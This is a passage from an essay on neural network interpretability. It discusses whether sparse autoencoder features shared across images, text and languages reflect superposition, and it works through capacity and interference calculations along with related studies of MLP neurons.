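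Shared features can also be useful in practice. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, divided a dictionary into picture-only, text-only and shared features, and trained the shared features to respond alike to a picture and its text. They did this at the middle layer of two LLaVA models and InternVL3. They then scored each answer by the fraction of its shared features that the picture also activated. If an answer activates 40 shared features and the picture activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75.

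Training the models to prefer higher-scoring answers made them describe fewer things that weren't in the picture. This worked better than training on another language model's preferences, which tended to reward cautious phrases such as "appears to be". The shared features therefore carry information about whether an answer fits a picture. But Liang and colleagues fixed the size of each part of their dictionaries in advance and rewarded agreement between images and text in the shared part, so the dictionaries can't show how much images and text share in the models themselves.

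### Whether architecture explains the difference

Architecture plausibly explains some of the difference between CLIP and generative models. CLIP is trained only to make the outputs of its two encoders comparable, whereas a generative model has to produce the word "bridge" from a picture of a bridge. If the model represents the picture along the direction that already leads to that word, it can reuse what it learned from text.

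Sharing layers doesn't guarantee shared directions, though. LLaVA-NeXT and the frozen Gemma model both process images and text with the same weights from the first layer, yet in both models the two are represented largely separately for much of the network. Depth seems to matter at least as much as architecture. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on its middle layer, and an earlier layer might have shown less sharing between images and text. CLIP's training method can't be the only cause of the split, because Papadimitriou and colleagues also found it in AIMv2, which was trained partly to predict the next piece of its input.

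The autoencoders for Sonnet were trained only on text, so they could not learn image-only features. Those for CLIP were trained on both images and text, so they could learn separate features for each. This difference in training would produce some contrast in the results even if the two models represented images and text in the same way.

The test on Claude is also much easier to pass. Suppose a text feature's direction is 61 degrees from the model's direction for the same concept in pictures, the average for the 65 labelled objects. A picture of the concept then gives the feature a reading of 49% of full strength. Unless its threshold is high, the feature will be active on photographs of the concept and look multimodal. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to a photograph therefore shows that the directions for pictures and text overlap, but not that they are the same. Some of Sonnet's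 features also fired on many pictures regardless of what they showed, as one would expect if pictures had their own offset.

A fair comparison would apply the method of Lee and colleagues to a generative model, which they name as a next step. Researchers would train separate dictionaries on picture tokens and text tokens at each layer, pair the features by their average activation over a picture and its caption, and measure the angle between the features in each pair. If architecture explains the difference, the angles should shrink with depth to about the 34 degrees that separate two dictionaries for the same modality. Neurons would not need pairing, because the same neuron processes both kinds of token, so researchers could check whether it responds to the same concept in each.

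## What sharing implies about superposition and capacity

Many sparse autoencoder features respond to one concept in several languages, while neurons in the same networks often seem to respond to a mix of concepts. Researchers commonly infer that the network stores shared concepts in superposition. This inference holds only if the shared features match directions in the model itself, the neurons mix unrelated concepts, a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, and all the evidence concerns the same part of the network. Studies of languages, images and neurons only partly support the first two conditions, and support for the other two is weaker. Sharing features also reduces the shortage of neurons that superposition is meant to solve.

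### How much room sharing saves

Suppose a model represents 100,000 concepts in 50 languages. If it stores every concept separately in every language, it needs 100,000 × 50 = 5 million directions. If it stores each concept once and marks the language separately, it needs 100,000 + 50 = 100,050, because it can represent "bridge" in French as the sum of a "bridge" direction and a "French" direction.

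An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls this kind of representation "composition" and distinguishes it from superposition. Both produce vectors that are sums of several directions, but composition can use perpendicular directions, whereas superposition begins when there are more directions than dimensions.

Composition loses some information. If a vector is the sum of directions for "bridge", "river", "French" and "English", it doesn't show which word was in which language. A model that handles mixed text may therefore also need some directions that combine a concept with a language, which would put the true number of directions between the two totals.

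Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Its 32 layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all.

| | Stored separately | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed | 5,000,000 | 100,050 |
| Per dimension of the residual stream | 1,221 | 24 |
| Per neuron in one layer | 349 | 7 |
| Per neuron in the whole model | 10.9 | 0.2 |

Sharing cuts the number of features per dimension of the residual stream by a factor of 50, but that still leaves 24 concepts per dimension. Sharing would remove the need for superposition there only if the model represented fewer than about 4,050 concepts.

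The last row differs because the whole model has enough neurons to give each shared concept its own, with most left over, but too few to do the same for the separate concepts. This assumes that a concept needs a neuron in only one layer, as the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B suggest for some names, and it ignores everything else that neurons do. The figure of 100,000 is also only illustrative. Still, the same amount of sharing could leave superposition unavoidable in the stream but unnecessary in the neurons.

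### The cost of interference

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 300 concepts are active at equal strength, each adds an error of about that size to the reading of any other concept. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number:

noise ≈ √300 × 0.0156 ≈ 0.27

An active concept has a reading of 1, so noise of 0.27 would seldom hide it. The larger problem is that absent concepts might seem present. Suppose a concept counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and the noise follows a bell curve. With 300 active concepts, about 3.2% of the absent ones would pass this threshold by chance.

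| Active concepts | Noise | False readings among 100,050 directions | False readings among 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | Almost none | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 69 | 3,400 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3,200 | 160,000 |

Sharing cuts the number of false readings by a factor of 50, but the number of active concepts matters far more. With 30 active concepts, even the 5 million separate directions would cause almost no errors. With 300, even shared directions would produce ten times as many false readings as true ones.

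This calculation is pessimistic for a trained model, because training can move directions apart where their overlap does harm. It also treats all active concepts as equally strong, though many are weak.

### Concepts that rarely occur together

Elhage and colleagues explain which overlaps do harm. In their toy models, a ReLU follows each reading. If concept *i* has direction *W*ᵢ with length 1, and only *i* is active, then the error on another concept *j* is

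error = ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

If the directions for two concepts overlap positively, activating one produces a false reading of the other. A negative overlap does harm only when both concepts are active, so two concepts that never occur together can point in opposite directions without interfering with each other.

For example, a single dimension could represent Korean text as +1 and HTTP requests as −1. Either is easy to read when it occurs alone, but when both occur they cancel and neither can be detected, which gives a squared error of 2. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur in 0.01%, and the average error is 0.0002. Leaving out HTTP requests would give an average error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. If the two never occur together, sharing the dimension adds no error.

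To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained models on artificial concepts, making some pairs always occur together and others never. The models represented concepts that never occurred together as opposite directions. They put concepts that always occurred together at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, they merged such a pair into one direction that represented the sum.

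In a model with 10 dimensions and two groups of 10 concepts, each group had its own set of nearly perpendicular directions, so an input from one group caused little interference even though the model was in superposition. If real models do the same, the noise estimate of 0.27 is too high, because concepts active on the same token are often related and 4,096 dimensions have ample room for 300 perpendicular directions.

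A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so the neuron can't represent two concepts with opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with five such neurons could instead represent ten concepts using pairs of neurons. When each concept was present at most 4% of the time, each activated its own pair, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. When each concept was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single concept, and the model left out the less important ones.

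If a model represents each concept with a pair of neurons, Korean might activate neurons 1 and 2, and HTTP requests neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 responds to both concepts, but each pair identifies only one. Confusion arises only when both concepts occur together, because all three neurons are then active, including the pair 2 and 3, which represents something else. Korean and HTTP requests rarely occur at the same token, so superposition would predict neurons like the one in the 2023 one-layer model that responded to both.

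However, the same reasoning does not explain why languages share a direction. The toy models merged only concepts that occurred together, and the English word "bridge" and its French translation "pont" almost never occur at the same token. A model that represented them as two concepts could give them unrelated or even opposite directions with little interference. A shared direction makes more sense if the two words have similar effects on the text that follows. Toy models that merely reproduce their input are not trained to predict those effects.

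The directions for pictures and text in CLIP support this distinction. For labelled objects, their average cosine similarity was 0.49, compared with about 0.04 for two random directions in a space of 512 to 768 dimensions. Packing unrelated concepts together is unlikely to produce an overlap more than ten times the chance level between directions with the same meaning.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

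A network can have enough neurons for all its concepts and still not align each concept with its own neuron, as when two perpendicular concept directions lie at an angle to the axes of two neurons. The nonlinear function should discourage this, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that its influence can be weak. Aligning concepts with neurons helps mainly on inputs where the concepts occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, that may be only one input in 10,000, and regularisation or random noise in training can easily outweigh such a rare benefit. Sparsity therefore reduces the harm to performance from superposition, and also from neurons that respond to several concepts when there is no superposition.

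Some calculations produce neurons that look mixed because of how they work. A network can multiply two numbers using

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

With *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Neurons that help compute the squares respond to *x* + *y* or *x* − *y*, so each appears to respond to both *x* and *y*. The problem has only two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. The post's author accepts that such cases don't explain neurons that respond strongly to plainly unrelated things, and expects superposition to explain a substantial share of mixed neurons.

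Concepts may also come to share a neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as concepts, so every concept could have had its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that random starting weights can place several concepts close to the same neuron, and that noise or a training penalty favouring sparsity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues proved this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

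A simple calculation shows how common such accidents could be. If 1,000 concepts each start closest to one of 10,000 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that land on the same neuron is

(1,000 × 999 / 2) / 10,000 ≈ 50

About 50 pairs would share a neuron even though at least nine neurons in ten had no concept at all.

Studies can also count a neuron as mixed when it isn't. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs behind an apparently mixed neuron may share a word form. A neuron that responds to both riverbanks and finance may simply detect the word "bank". Multilingual text adds more cases, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. A neuron that detects only those four letters could count as polysemantic in a test of meaning and as multilingual in a test of languages.

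Broad measures of overlap have a similar problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class in several datasets. The sets for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with an expected 30% for random sets. This overlap is not evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, because both classes consist of film reviews and many of the shared neurons may respond to films or to opinions.

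Mixed responses alone therefore don't show what causes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter standard of evidence: researchers should specify a decoder, use it to recover the concepts, and show that it can recover more concepts than there are neurons. A list of neuron labels provides neither the number of recoverable concepts nor the angles between concepts.

### From the residual stream to the neurons

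Most of the dictionaries that show sharing across languages were trained on the residual stream, while the argument about mixing concerns MLP neurons. Superposition can occur in either place, but evidence from one doesn't settle whether it occurs in the other. A stream with 4,096 dimensions might contain 100,000 overlapping directions even if each neuron that writes to it has a single function.

The width of a dictionary doesn't establish superposition in the stream either, because one concept can split into many features. In CLIP, most of the gain in the monosemanticity score came from dictionaries with no more features than dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a more careful measure, an effective number of features calculated from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations. By this measure, four equally active features count as four, but if one supplies 97% of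 the activity and the others 1% each, they count as only about 1.2, so rarely used features don't inflate the total. The measure still depends on the dictionary, so features that split by language would raise the number even if the model hadn't changed.

Using the number of directions to estimate the number of concepts also assumes that each concept has its own direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. In another experiment, two vectors each made the model perform one task, but their sum made it perform an unrelated third task. If a direction's meaning can change with its strength, the number of directions is a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

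Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the result shows how a model can respond to unusual inputs rather than how it normally represents concepts. This is a good reason to be careful when steering at ten times a feature's natural maximum, but a weaker objection to the finding that ordinary translations activate the same features.

### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

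Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the two parts of the network really do differ. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need for compression anywhere. It has four premises:

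- Superposition throughout the network would cause too much noise.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A method that breaks a small model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The premise about need is the easiest to support. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons all write to the same 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, or 112 neurons per dimension. Each neuron belongs to only one layer, but the stream has to carry results from many layers at once.

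The premise about noise draws on the difference between storing concepts and computing with them. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, an earlier post that Linsefors worked on, the aim is to fit many small circuits into one large network. The large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit would need *d* neurons per layer by itself, and at most *z* circuits are active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest number of circuits that fit is

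*T* ≈ *D*² / (*z*² *d*²)

The number of concepts the network can store grows exponentially with *D*, but the number of circuits it can run grows only as *D*².

A layer of 16,384 neurons has room for 4,096 circuits if each circuit has 4 neurons to itself. If the circuits share neurons and only 10 are active at once, the formula allows about 168,000, or 41 times as many. If 100 are active, it allows only about 1,700, fewer than without sharing. The break-even point is 64 active circuits. These figures are rough because the formula omits constants, but they show that superposition in the neurons helps only when few circuits are active at once.

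Noise builds up because active circuits leak into inactive ones, which then pass errors back in the next layer. Without correction, the error grows by a factor of roughly √(*Td*/*D*) per layer. If the circuits would need 40 times as many neurons as the network has, that factor is 6.3, and the error grows ten-thousandfold in five layers. The construction avoids this by assuming that small errors don't activate inactive circuits, which a ReLU can achieve by setting small readings to zero.

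The returning noise first appears in the second layer of computation, so it doesn't affect a network with only one layer. In the older evidence, the neuron that mixed Korean with HTTP requests came from a one-layer transformer, and the toy models that mixed concepts in their neurons also had a single hidden layer. Superposition could explain those neurons and still be rare in deep models.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a toy model that appeared to use superposition to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. It traced the model's advantage instead to a noisy residual stream, which mixed the inputs and so changed which outputs training rewarded. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

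None of this proves that superposition is impractical in deep layers. The post's construction works across many layers when few circuits are active, and the post leaves open whether layer normalisation could reduce noise further. Language models also tolerate small changes to the residual stream, which is consistent with some error correction there. This tolerance weakens the premise that error correction isn't worthwhile, but it doesn't show that neurons compute in superposition.

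### Fewer parts than neurons

The premise about active parts relies on a measurement of a real but small language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) broke the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer into simple pieces called subcomponents. They trained these so that few were necessary on any one token and so that removing any combination of the unnecessary ones changed the output as little as possible.

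The model has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 12,288 in total. The method found 9,972 active subcomponents in the whole model, including the attention layers. In the second layer, it found 848, of which 386 were in the attention matrices. That leaves about 460 for an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons.

When Braun and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to the method from half to four times the usual number, the number of active pieces did not increase, so a shortage of available pieces doesn't explain the low number. In contrast, dictionaries for the same model did split into more features as they grew.

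The method's main weakness is that it misses a good deal of what the model learned. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. With random portions of the unimportant ones removed instead, it matched the original at 27% of its training. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and superposition would also pack them most tightly.

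Even an accurate total below the number of neurons would not show that each neuron is readable. If 460 mechanisms each involve dozens of neurons, the neurons could look thoroughly mixed without any superposition. A method that found the right directions would then still be more useful than a list of neurons. The result is also consistent with a lot of superposition in the stream, as Linsefors expects, because there are 9,972 subcomponents and the stream has only 768 dimensions.

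### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also addresses the obvious objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings that models store *F* facts in roughly *F* log *F* parameters, close to the theoretical optimum. They also show how to build an MLP that reaches this rate without training it.

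One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million parameters. If the rule held exactly, with logarithms in base 2, the layer could store about 7.7 million facts, or 540 per neuron. The true number depends on a constant that the rule leaves out, but facts can greatly outnumber neurons.

Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether a fact is a concept. To answer that Paris is the capital of France, a model needs to turn one combination of concepts into another, but it doesn't need a separate signal for the fact itself. A thousand neurons with one concept each form almost 500,000 pairs, so combinations of readable neurons could support many facts. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts. But if a layer stored facts as arbitrary combinations, its neurons would respond to many unrelated inputs, and most researchers would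 call them polysemantic.

Anthropic's researchers remain divided. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every neuron or feature had one clear meaning. All of them communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so the weights can strongly connect two units that are never active together. Such connections can be useless or even harm the model's predictions.

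Superposition in the residual stream could explain why a neuron responds weakly to unrelated concepts even if the model uses it for only one thing. The stream represents many concepts in overlapping directions, so unrelated concepts can slightly change the neuron's input. This would not explain a neuron that responds strongly to both Korean and HTTP requests.

### Whether a lack of room forces sharing

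Evidence suggests that sharing increases with model size. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does, and in Gemma 3, the feature overlap between a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the other script stands out more clearly from chance as the models grow. Sharing saves space, as superposition does, but if a shortage of space were the reason for it, we would expect small models to share the most.

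Larger models have more room for separate directions for each language, yet they appear to use fewer of them. This is good evidence that a lack of room is not the main cause of sharing. We can infer little from it about whether superposition exists, because a large model may share concepts between languages and still have far more concepts than dimensions.

The trend is not decisive, because a model short of capacity can also leave concepts out. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a concept could have its own dimension, share one with others, or not be represented at all. A small model that never learned the Serbian word for "Olympic" has no representation of that word to share with English. Its low overlap between the two languages would then come from a lack of capacity, even though sharing would have saved space.

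Limited capacity can also make concepts coarser. Cammarata's small image classifiers, for example, had one neuron for many kinds of car. A small language model might have one broad feature for bridges, monuments and towers. If that feature responded in several languages, the languages would share a coarser concept, and a simple measure of overlap could make the model look more multilingual than a larger model that makes finer distinctions.

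Learned abstraction explains the size trend more directly. A concept that a language model learns from English text becomes useful in other languages if all of them activate the same direction. The benefit is greatest for rare languages. If a language supplies 0.1% of the training text, and the concept is equally common in every language, the model can learn a shared direction from 1,000 times as many examples as a separate one. This advantage doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions, but it does require the model to match different words that have the same meaning, and larger models may do this better.

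Data, depth and training length could also explain the trend. Larger models often train on more text, which gives them more opportunities to connect translations. Harrasse and colleagues removed a gap in Arabic just by changing the mix of languages. Larger models also usually have more layers, and the extra steps between input and output may let them share more. Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models lacked the rise in sharing that their deeper ones showed. The comparison between Haiku and the smaller model doesn't separate these causes.

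### Observations that would separate the explanations

For mixed neurons, a shortage of neurons, chance and rotated concepts lead to different predictions:

| Test | Shortage of neurons | Chance early in training | Rotated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover as many concepts as possible from one MLP layer | More concepts than neurons | Possibly fewer than neurons | No more than neurons |
| Retrain with new random weights | Concepts that rarely meet share neurons again | Different groups each time | Different mixtures each time |
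| Add many more neurons | Mixing disappears | Mixing becomes rarer but remains | Mixing can remain unchanged |

Retraining is especially informative because superposition should produce related patterns in separate models. Elhage and colleagues found that how often concepts occur together strongly influences which ones overlap. If sharing were purely due to chance, Korean would be as likely to share a neuron with HTTP requests as with Korean names. A blind comparison with random pairs would test Cammarata's account on the same models. Researchers should run these tests on deep models and separate positive from negative activations.

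To find out why languages share features, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one respect. They could train models of several widths with the same depth, text and number of training steps, and regularly measure how much the features active on translations overlap. If limited capacity forces sharing, the narrowest models that have learned both languages should share most. If training length is the cause, small models should catch up when trained for longer. If sharing comes from abstraction, it should increase as models learn to apply what they learn in one language to another, even in models with ample capacity.

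Adjusting weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can vary superposition without changing a model's size or data. In toy models with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that adjusting this penalty changed how many features the models represented. The same adjustment in a multilingual model would help separate the two effects. If superposition rose and fell while the overlap in features between translations stayed the same, limited capacity could not be why the languages share features.
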